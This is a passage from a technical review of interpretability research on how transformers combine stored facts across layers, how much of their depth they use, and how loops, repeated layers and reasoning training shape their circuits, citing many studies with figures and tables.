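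The models' mistakes are better evidence. In some runs, the researchers removed from the training data every two-hop question that began with a particular fact, such as who Bob's boss is, but kept the plain question "Who is Bob's boss?" The models learned the fact but couldn't use it as a first hop. Similarly, when a fact was removed from the second position, the models couldn't use it as a second hop. Yet they could answer new two-hop questions if each fact had already appeared in the right position in some other question. Two separate tables would produce this pattern, but a single table that the model could consult twice would not.

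Models trained with only 4 relationships instead memorised each two-hop answer separately, barely learned the single facts, and couldn't answer any new question. Storing two copies of the single facts would have taken about half the space. But the training data had ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, and with so few relationships, improving on one two-hop question reduced the total error 2.5 times as much as improving on one single fact. The researchers think the models filled up with separate answers early on, leaving no room for the facts. So training doesn't always find the more compact scheme, and two small transformers can answer the same kind of question in quite different ways.

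Nobody has observed the two tables in these models. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read the bridge entity from the activations, but the classifiers did hardly better than for an arbitrary relationship of the first person. The classifiers also did no better on models that seemed to combine facts than on models that had memorised the answers.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) also shows this dependence on training. The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. For one group, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mixture of formats, the smallest model correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about people from this group who were not in the fine-tuning data.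 For a second group, whose biographies gave only single facts, it correctly answered 1% of the two-hop questions, although it got 82% of the one-hop questions right. Without the combined facts, GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters did no better on the second group.

Karmim and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to a lack of exposure rather than capacity. This is compatible with the two-copy argument, since a model can have room for a second copy and never receive the training that would write it. But their result is weaker evidence for the argument than the pattern of mistakes above, because the training text contained combined facts about the people in the first group, and the model may have recalled some of them. The researchers conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

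### When the second lookup comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested Llama and Pythia models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters on real facts. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find out what a vector in the residual stream encodes, they copied it into another prompt written to elicit a description of the entity, and checked whether the output named Lennon.

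In all six models, the bridge entity tended to appear in earlier layers than the answer. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at about layer 13 or 14. When the model could recall both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge appeared later, at about layer 12. Biran and colleagues suggest that in such cases the second lookup starts in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. But in two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

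Researchers tested the idea by taking a vector from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier layer and running the model from there, so that the model could use its early layers again. This corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt.

This is an upper estimate, because a failure counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such combinations, and some may have worked by luck. The method also gives the model extra layers of computation, so a success doesn't prove that the later layers lacked the fact. Still, the result shows that in many failures the model had the information it needed and could have answered with another pass through some of its layers.

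If some of these failures occur because a fact has no second copy, then pretrained models don't store every fact at every depth. They may store many facts at more than one depth, since Hochman and colleagues found a second, deeper retrieval path for about four in five of their prompts. Such uneven storage would explain why the same model can combine some pairs of facts but not others.

### The right layers are not enough

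If layer order were the whole problem, placing the facts in the right order should fix it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned models on the facts behind 693 such chains. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

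Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Balesni and colleagues point out that the order of the layers that store the facts can't fully explain this, because about half of the pairs would be in the right order even if the model stored facts at random depths.

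They then forced Llama to store the facts in the order it would need them. In one stage of training they updated only the first 12 or so layers, on facts like Russ's marriage, and in another only the next 12, on facts like Hay's birthplace. The model still answered at chance level. An extra training signal that pushed it to represent Hay halfway through the question didn't help either.

However, Llama could sometimes combine two facts if only one was invented. For example, after learning that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real facts involved. Assuming it needed to know the real fact, it succeeded on roughly a third of the questions it could have answered.

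Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce a vector that makes it *write* "Hay", while from a fact about where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the vector it gets when it *reads* "Hay". If the two vectors differ, the second lookup fails even when the fact is in the right layer. This would also explain why writing out the steps helps, since the model then reads the name it wrote and gets the second vector. It doesn't explain why one real fact is enough, a result the researchers call surprising.

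On real facts, they found that frontier models also did worse when answering directly than when writing out the steps, although the gap seemed smaller for larger models. Models may have memorised some of those answers, and the comparison is too old to be much evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Answers without a second lookup

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found direct evidence of the mismatch. They trained a small GPT-2 model on single facts, took the vector it produced for the bridge entity, and inserted it where the entity's name would normally appear in the second question. The model couldn't produce the answer from this vector. They then added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so that "Hay", for example, is both the question and the answer. With these examples, the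 model could use the inserted vector, and it could answer two-hop questions even though it hadn't trained on any.

But the model doesn't seem to make two lookups. A much simpler network learned to do the same thing with only one layer, so it has no later layer for a second lookup. This network keeps a row of scores for every word and adds up the rows for the words in the question. In the earlier example, the row for "Hay" gives a high score to Hay, because of the extra examples, and to Showing, because Hay was born there. The row for "Russ" also has to give Hay a high score. Training favours solutions in which rows share as much structure as possible, so the row for "Russ" comes to resemble the row for "Hay" and picks up some of its score for Showing. The rows for the relationships then shift the total towards people or cities.

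The result is a direct link from Russ to Showing, although no training example connected them. Accuracy was close to 100% with one type of first-hop relationship, but fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine, both in the simple network and in full transformers.

A correct answer to a new combination of facts therefore doesn't prove that a model looked up one fact and then the other. The same kind of link might explain why one real fact is enough. Learning that someone's favourite language is Scala could make the model's representation of that person resemble its representation of Scala, which is already linked to Scala's creator. Lin and colleagues report such links in larger fine-tuned language models whenever the models gave correct two-hop answers. Balesni and colleagues regard their result as definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. But if a direct link produced the answers,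 the model combined the facts during training rather than while answering the question.

A model can also have both mechanisms. Balesni and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers found true two-hop circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside shortcuts to the same answers. These are parallel routes in the strict sense, and a model with both might still answer correctly if one failed.

### Two hops through the prompt

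When all the facts are in the prompt, attention heads in any layer can read them, so the model doesn't need any stored copies. If missing copies were the only obstacle, two-hop questions of this kind should be easy.

Combining two facts from the prompt is not easy for moderately trained models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, some of them transformers and others with architectures that replace attention. In one test, the prompt gives three people's birth years, then introduces three more people and identifies whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to complete a sentence about when one of these newcomers was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and every other model stayed within 5 points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated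 text removed most of the transformers' advantage. When the prompt gave the person's birth year directly and had no unrelated text, all the models got at least 99% right.

So the second hop is hard to learn even when stored copies can't be the problem, possibly because the order of the layers still matters. One head has to identify the person, and a head in a later layer has to retrieve that person's birth year. The model would then need the retrieval operation at two depths, even though it doesn't need the facts stored there.

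The failure probably reflects limited training more than a fixed limit of transformers. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill. The models that failed were trained on about a trillion tokens, roughly a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama-3.1-8B. When Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the prompt among ten distracting chains, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some two-hop questions directly.

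### One copy, used several times

Looped transformers test the two-copy argument more directly. They send the residual stream through the same block of layers several times, so a second pass can look up a new fact in the same weights, and the model should need only one copy of each fact. These models are trained with the loop, unlike models whose layers are repeated only after training.

In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined small models with a block of four layers. One of the models always ran its block six times in training. Each question gives a starting entity and a series of relationships, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain. Training never shows the model the intermediate steps, but linear classifiers could still read the intermediate entities from the residual stream, where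 they appeared in the order of the chain.

To test whether the model uses these entities, the researchers took ten-hop chains and replaced the part of the vector that encodes the current entity with the same part from another chain. The entities that followed and the final answer changed to match the replacement. They then took the replacement from a chain that had reached the *same* entity through different relationships. If the remaining relationships were the same, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The later steps therefore depend on which entity the model has reached and hardly at all on how it got there. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse in their adding networks and mostly failed to find it.

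Massoli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters can memorise about the same amount. Any saving in parameters on two-hop questions therefore has to come from using each stored fact more than once. Measuring how many facts a looped model can combine per parameter, as the bit-counting study did for ordinary transformers, would show how large the saving is.

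Looped models can also retrieve facts earlier. A separate experiment tested models on single facts about up to 100,000 invented people. Looped models that ran their block eight times reached half their final score, measured in bits, after 23 to 61% of their depth. Ordinary models of equal depth and width needed 81 to 88%, which would leave few layers for a second lookup. But this timing depends on the training method. When the researchers trained looped models to give the answer after every pass, nearly all the information was available after the first pass.

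The looped models may be an imperfect test of the two-copy argument. Those trained with six passes reached 80% accuracy on 13-hop chains by the sixth pass, so they must cover more than two hops per pass on average. Within a single pass, the four layers run in a fixed order, as in any other transformer, so to make two lookups in one pass, the block would need to store some facts at two depths, or store direct links that skip a step.

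## Does reasoning use the full depth of the network?

Ordinary pretrained models show little sign of using more of their layers on harder problems, although the usual measurements can miss work that late layers do for a single token. We might expect harder problems to use more layers because, within one pass, a layer can build only on the results of earlier layers, so each step of reasoning needs layers after the ones that did the previous step. For example, a model that looks up one fact and then another needs some layers left over for the second lookup.

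### Measuring depth use

Researchers call the part of a network that does substantial work its effective depth, and they estimate it in several ways. The simplest is to measure how much each layer changes the residual stream. If $h_l$ is the stream before layer $l$, the layer's relative contribution is

$$\frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream. A vector that points against the stream partly erases its contents, while one that points along it strengthens them. This length ratio is biased against late layers because the stream usually grows longer as layers add to it, and later additions look small by comparison.

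Researchers can also skip a layer $s$, passing its input straight to the next layer, and see how much a later layer $l$ changes its own contribution:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

The bars mark quantities from the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means that skipping layer $s$ doesn't change what layer $l$ does. In a variant, the researchers skip the layer only at earlier tokens and measure the change only at later ones, which shows whether later tokens use anything the layer computes.

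The logit lens reads the answer out early. It applies the model's final normalisation and final matrix, $W_U$, to the stream at layer $l$, as though the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\tilde p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

If the right answer already has the highest probability at layer 20, the later layers didn't have to compute it. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that the later layers do compute it, because layer 20 may hold the answer in a form that the final matrix can't decode.

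### What changes halfway

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied these measurements to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of their tests used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, several things change near the middle of the network:

| Measurement | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Relative contribution | Fairly steady | Much smaller, except in the last few layers |
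| Direction | After the earliest layers, mostly erases | Strengthens what is there |
| Effect of skipping a layer on later layers | Large | Small |
| Effect on later tokens | Large | Almost none, except for a few layers at the top |
| Effect on the current token's output | Large | About equally large |
| Logit lens | Far from the final prediction | Moves steadily towards it |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later use. They consider this wasteful, since most uses of a model depend only on its few most likely tokens.

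But refining the prediction may include some of the reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues report that the MLP blocks that produce the answers to sums in Llama3-8B are all in the second half of the network. These blocks act at the last token, for immediate output, so in these tests the arithmetic itself would look like refinement. The tests also keep the text fixed, whereas in ordinary use a late layer that changes the next word also changes the model's input at every later step.

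Qwen 3 32B is an exception to this pattern. Its early layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier tokens. They seem to collect information until about layer 40, where a single layer combines most of it. The late layers contribute more than the early ones but still have little effect on later tokens.

### Harder problems at the same depth

To test whether harder problems need deeper layers, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

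$$d = \sum_l l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

The tests used maths problems of increasing difficulty and questions with an increasing number of hops, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with either the difficulty of the problems or the number of hops.

They also looked at individual problems by replacing one token's vector at a given layer with an uninformative average. All the numbers in a sum stopped mattering at about the same point, near the middle of the network. If the model had solved the sum one step at a time, the numbers for the later steps should have stayed important until deeper layers.

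The depth score counts only a layer's effects on *later* tokens, so it barely changes if a late layer carries out the last step of a problem at the token where the answer is due. Two hops may also fit into the first half of a network, as they usually did when Llama 3 8B answered correctly in the experiments by Biran and colleagues. The erasure test doesn't have the first limitation, and it is the better evidence that these models don't work through a sum layer by layer.

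To find out what a deeper model does with its extra layers, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the large model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of them should have been hard to predict from the small model. The researchers conclude that the large model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

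This comparison covers only one pair of models. Both must turn the same input tokens into similar predictions, so some match by relative depth is expected. A linear map could also predict most of a vector but miss a small component that determines the answer to a hard problem. Greater depth still seems to help. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after controlling for width.

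### Does training for long reasoning help?

Some models learn to write long chains of thought before they answer. If they also learned to do more computation in each forward pass, their effective depth should increase. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared four Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought.

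They defined effective depth numerically. By one definition, it ends where layers switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it. By another, it ends where the gap between the logit lens and the final prediction falls to half its maximum. (They measured the gap by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) On GSM8K, these points came at the following fractions of the network:

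| Model size | Layers | Switch in direction, original | Switch in direction, long reasoning | Half the gap, original | Half the gap, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Training models for long reasoning makes no consistent difference to how much of the network's depth they use. Hu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way reason better because they write more, not because they compute more per token.

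The table also shows that estimates of effective depth are sensitive to the task and the definition used. The 0.07 would mean that the smallest long-reasoning model finishes its computation by the second of its 28 layers, yet the same measure gives 0.75 and 0.89 for that model on two other tasks. For the original 32B model, effective depth is 73% of the network by one definition and 91% by the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

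They found no clear effect of difficulty. Their easiest task was HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and their hardest was AIME, a high-school maths contest. In five of the six models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the switch in direction came three or four layers later on AIME. But in the 32B models, the logit-lens gap closed one or two layers earlier on AIME. The tasks also differ in many ways besides difficulty.

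### Family stories with more and more steps

Most tokens in a written solution to a maths problem are easy, as Nguyen and colleagues found for deduction. An average over all of them could hide extra computation on the few hard ones. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by requiring a single-token answer. Their stories state a chain of family relations and end with an incomplete sentence. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the last sentence stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael, which should be "daughter". The task gets harder as the chain grows from two relations to ten.

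In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also solved few of the stories. This is modest evidence that some pretrained models need more depth for harder problems.

Unusually, the last layers of Phi-4-Reasoning discarded many correct answers. On stories with ten relations, the logit lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where the most likely token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompts didn't match the format the model was trained on.

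The researchers also traced when the information moves. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", then copied a single vector from the original run into the changed one. With $D$ as the logit difference between the original prediction and the new one, the share of the original prediction that this restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

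As long as copying the vector at the changed word restores the prediction, the other tokens haven't yet picked up the information that decides the answer. In longer stories, copying the vector stopped restoring the prediction at an earlier layer, so the models began combining the relations sooner. In longer stories about siblings, the information also tended to reach the final token sooner, but this didn't hold for stories with more varied relations. Starting earlier lets a model use more layers, but it differs from the deeper computation that Csordás and colleagues looked for.

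Finetuning made the pattern clearer. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, the models solved long stories in later layers than short ones and used much more of their depth to combine relations. They also lost their general ability to write text, and their accuracy fell on stories longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had no layers left for the extra steps.

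When the researchers instead trained only a small addition to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. The logit lens then showed answers appearing at about the same layer for every story length, but patching still showed that the models used more layers on longer stories.

Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and found that later steps used deeper layers, so the transformer architecture doesn't force models to use a fixed depth. But finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem had only a marginal effect on how it used its layers. A general-purpose model also needs layers to assemble words from tokens and to prepare its output, which may leave it less room to adapt.

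### Why multiple-choice tests made layers look spare

Studies that simply removed layers seemed to show much more redundancy. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, although performance on maths collapsed.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that the scoring method explains part of this. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave the listed answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage.

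When a test compares the probabilities of a few options, the model only has to rank the correct one highest once, whereas a written solution takes many correct choices in a row. Suppose that removing a layer spoils 1% of tokens at random. A single-token answer is then unaffected 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution has no spoiled tokens only 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}$). A model can recover from some bad tokens, so the real difference is smaller, but the same damage will still look far worse in written answers. Self-repair can also hide part of a removed layer's contribution, and a ranking test is especially likely to miss the remaining loss.

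Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends on shallow layers and reasoning on middle and deep ones:

| Task | Scoring | Where removing a layer hurts most | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value in a list, Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | First few layers | Up to 80 points |
| HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | Early layers | Up to 30 points |
| Multiple-choice maths, Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | Early and middle layers | Up to 6 points |
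| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 points |
| GSM8K with chain of thought, Llama-3.1-8B | Written answer | Early and middle layers | About 60 points or more |

The evidence for that division is weaker than it looks, because the task and the scoring method change together. The retrieval tasks are scored on probabilities and GSM8K on written answers, and the MMLU experiment shows that the scoring method alone can make deep layers appear important. The last row also doesn't fit the conclusion well, since Llama's written reasoning depends mostly on early and middle layers.

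Removing a single head in layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call such heads reasoning heads. But no later layer can build on this head's output, so it can't supply an intermediate result within a forward pass. It might choose the next step of the argument, or it might simply help the model write usable text. Testing whether removing it also ruins a plain writing task would help distinguish the two.

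The early removal results therefore overstated how many layers a model can do without. The written-answer results show that deep layers matter for solving problems in text, but they don't show that those layers do the reasoning.

### Running the middle layers twice

If some layers refine an answer step by step, running them again might refine it further. David Noel Ng's blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) describes RYS-XLarge, a model Ng made by repeating middle layers of an existing model without changing any weights. In mid-2024, it took first place on a public leaderboard that combined six benchmarks. Ng turned to newer models in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026).

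These posts are suggestive, but thousands of models competed on that leaderboard, so first place partly reflects luck. Anyone who tries many blocks of layers and keeps the best one will also tend to overestimate its benefit.

Small replications don't settle the matter. One used only 50 questions per benchmark. If repeating layers corrected five answers and spoiled one, the score would rise by 8 points. But even if repetition were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, six changed answers would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 22% of the time.

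Two controlled studies from February 2026 found much less. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran every possible block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times. Repeating any block made the model worse at WinoGrande, which tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and repeating some blocks reduced it nearly to guessing. The researchers think that repetition gives layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

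They got better results by averaging the stream after each repetition with its earlier versions:

$$\hat h^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the stream from the normal run and $h^{(t)}$ is the stream after repetition $t$. With this change, Gemma 2 2B rose from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K and from 68.8% to 69.5% on WinoGrande, which the researchers had also used to choose the block. Most of the gains across their tests were smaller than one standard error, and Llama 3 8B got worse on some tasks. Random noise of the same size generally did worse than repetition, so the extra pass probably helps a little.

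Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found that the benefit of repeating layers depends on how a model was trained. They compared ordinary models with *grown* ones, which start shallow and gain depth during training by copying their middle layers, after which the copies can change independently. Repeating a block of four middle layers after training rarely helped the ordinary models, but in the grown models it raised accuracy on some simple tasks, such as copying words, to as much as twice the original level. One extra pass brought most of the gain, and more than two often reduced it. The grown models also relied more on their late layers.

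In October 2026, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested repetition in a strong reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. They chose the block by how well the model predicted separate reasoning text, so they couldn't tune it to the benchmarks. They also trained smaller and larger Qwen3.5 models with a repeated block and compared each with a twin that had the same training but no repetition:

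| Model | Training with the repeated block | Test | Without repetition | With repetition | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | GSM8K | 89.4% | 91.4% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Short finetune | Average of both | 44.2% | 48.3% | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Short finetune | Average of both | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Short finetune | Average of both | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

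MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder maths problems. Without training, repetition brought no significant gain on either test, though the two-point difference on GSM8K does not rule out a small effect. With training, only the smallest model benefited.

Part of that benefit came from finishing answers before the token limit. Making the unrepeated 0.8B model stop reasoning and answer in time raised its score from 43.9% to 54.2%, a larger gain than repetition produced. When both versions were made to answer in time, the repeated block still added 2.3 points, so repetition does more than prevent unfinished answers.

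Repeating $m$ of a model's $N$ layers once multiplies the computation per token by about $(N+m)/N$, or 1.25 for Qwen3-8B. Comparing the looped model only with the original would leave out another way to use extra computation, which is to run a larger model. Qwen3-14B takes about a third more time than the looped 8B model on MATH-500 and scores 80.2%, compared with 76.6%.

### Is a block of layers a reasoning circuit?

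Ng's result could mean that the repeated layers form a "reasoning circuit" that does more reasoning on a second pass. But repeating the layers doesn't test whether reasoning needs them, or whether they can reason on their own. Testing that would require removing or isolating them.

The best blocks to repeat were at roughly 40 to 60% of the network's depth in Lys and colleagues' experiments, and at 45 to 60% in a study of nine architectures cited by Sukthanker and Cameron. Middle layers also tolerate skipping and reordering better than the first and last ones. They may be the easiest to repeat because they read and write the residual stream in similar forms, whatever the task. The small gains that Lys and colleagues found also extended beyond reasoning to HellaSwag.

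A block of layers is also a very coarse unit. The one in Qwen3-8B covered nine layers, a quarter of the network. Li and Subramani found that even single heads and MLPs serve many tasks, so a whole block of layers is unlikely to serve only one. The logic circuits that Hong and colleagues mapped consist of a few heads among hundreds, so a block that contains such heads also contains many other components.

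Grown models, which gain layers during training, come closest to having blocks that act as units. Kapl and colleagues found that one layer in every group of four uses the output of most of the layers before it, as in models trained with loops. But the training procedure copied layers in the middle of the network often enough to leave a repeating structure, and nobody has found the same regular pattern in ordinary models. Even in grown models, the repeated blocks could be used for any step-by-step computation. To show that a block is specific to reasoning, researchers would have to compare it with other blocks of the same length, on tasks that need reasoning and tasks that don't.

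## How does training shape the circuits?

Ordinary training doesn't fully determine a network's circuits. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different circuits if they start from different random weights. Later training for reasoning seems mostly to strengthen and combine abilities the model already has, although it can produce strategies the model almost never used before. Researchers can also train networks to form smaller, cleaner circuits, but so far only in small models and with major drawbacks.

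### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort. Each prompt contained 16 different whole numbers, usually between 1 and 256, and the model had to write them out from smallest to largest. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, although a single layer can do the task. They all saw the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

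All the trained networks sorted 16 numbers perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, accuracy stayed at 100% in some networks and fell to about zero in almost all the others. They call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. No network could sort without its first attention layer, so the second layer in a single-stage network is idle and does not serve as a backup.

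Two-stage networks sort longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks get them wrong. The numbers in longer lists are closer together. Sixteen numbers between 1 and 256 are about 15 apart on average, while 128 numbers are only 2 apart. A single-stage network spreads its attention over several of the next larger numbers, and its MLP blocks then seem to pick the right one. This fails when the candidates are close together. Single-stage networks can't sort even a short list of consecutive numbers.

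In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles cases where the next number is close, and in most of these networks it can do so alone if the next number is exactly one higher. The second layer matters more when the next number is further away. At intermediate distances, the first layer seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a chosen number, the second head usually attended to something between the current number and the chosen one. The two routes overlap a little, since at the smallest gaps, redirecting either head alone could change the answer in about 20% of cases.

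The relative size of the two layers' starting weights can determine which algorithm a network learns. With numbers up to 128 and starting weights of equal scale in both layers, 26% of networks learned a two-stage algorithm. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to 0%. A plausible reason is that the layer with larger weights learns faster. If the first layer solves the task early, training no longer pushes the second to become useful.

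Networks also tend to use a second stage, in their second layer, when the task is hard for their size. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Widening the residual stream from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the share of two-stage networks from all to none.

When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists than the two-stage networks, which use both layers. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. It is still an open question whether random starting weights matter this much in large models trained on ordinary text.

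### Does training for reasoning build new circuits?

After pretraining models on text, developers train many of them to reason. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward, for example by reaching a correct final answer. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate solutions from another source. This source is often a stronger model, in which case the method is called distillation.

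Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer of a model's weights than supervised finetuning does. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning had changed roughly 5 to 30% of them, and supervised finetuning 85 to 94%. The researchers then repeated two reinforcement learning runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models had nearly the same weights as those from the original runs and did at least as well on the tests.

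The changed weights are spread over almost every weight matrix in every layer, so they don't look like a separate reasoning module. Even 5% of a model with 7 billion parameters is 350 million weights. The share that changes also depends on what the model trains on. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised finetuning on a model's own correct answers changed about 9% of the weights, while a reinforcement learning method applied to unfamiliar text changed about 93%.

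Rounding explains part of the effect. Models usually store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction if each step is 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients are dense, and cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives a partly different explanation, that rounding amplifies a real bias in which weights change, because reinforcement learning changes the weights behind a matrix's strongest directions less often than chance would predict.

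The weights changed in two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. This might reflect a shared structure in the pretrained model. It might also reflect rounding, because a small update is enough to register as a change in a small weight, so small weights would appear in both runs whatever the model was learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the directions of the changes and found that different reinforcement learning models did not converge on shared directions. The number of changed weights is therefore weak evidence of whether the circuits are new.

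In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning training teaches. They used pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained base model and a version trained to reason. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. The categories are meant to capture kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they then learned a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

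Finally, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. If the base model can already carry out the steps and fails only at choosing when to use them, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model.

The results depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. On average, the hybrid closed 76% of the gap between the two models for those trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled ones. Two reasoning models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model show the contrast:

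| Reasoning model's training | Test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Distillation | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

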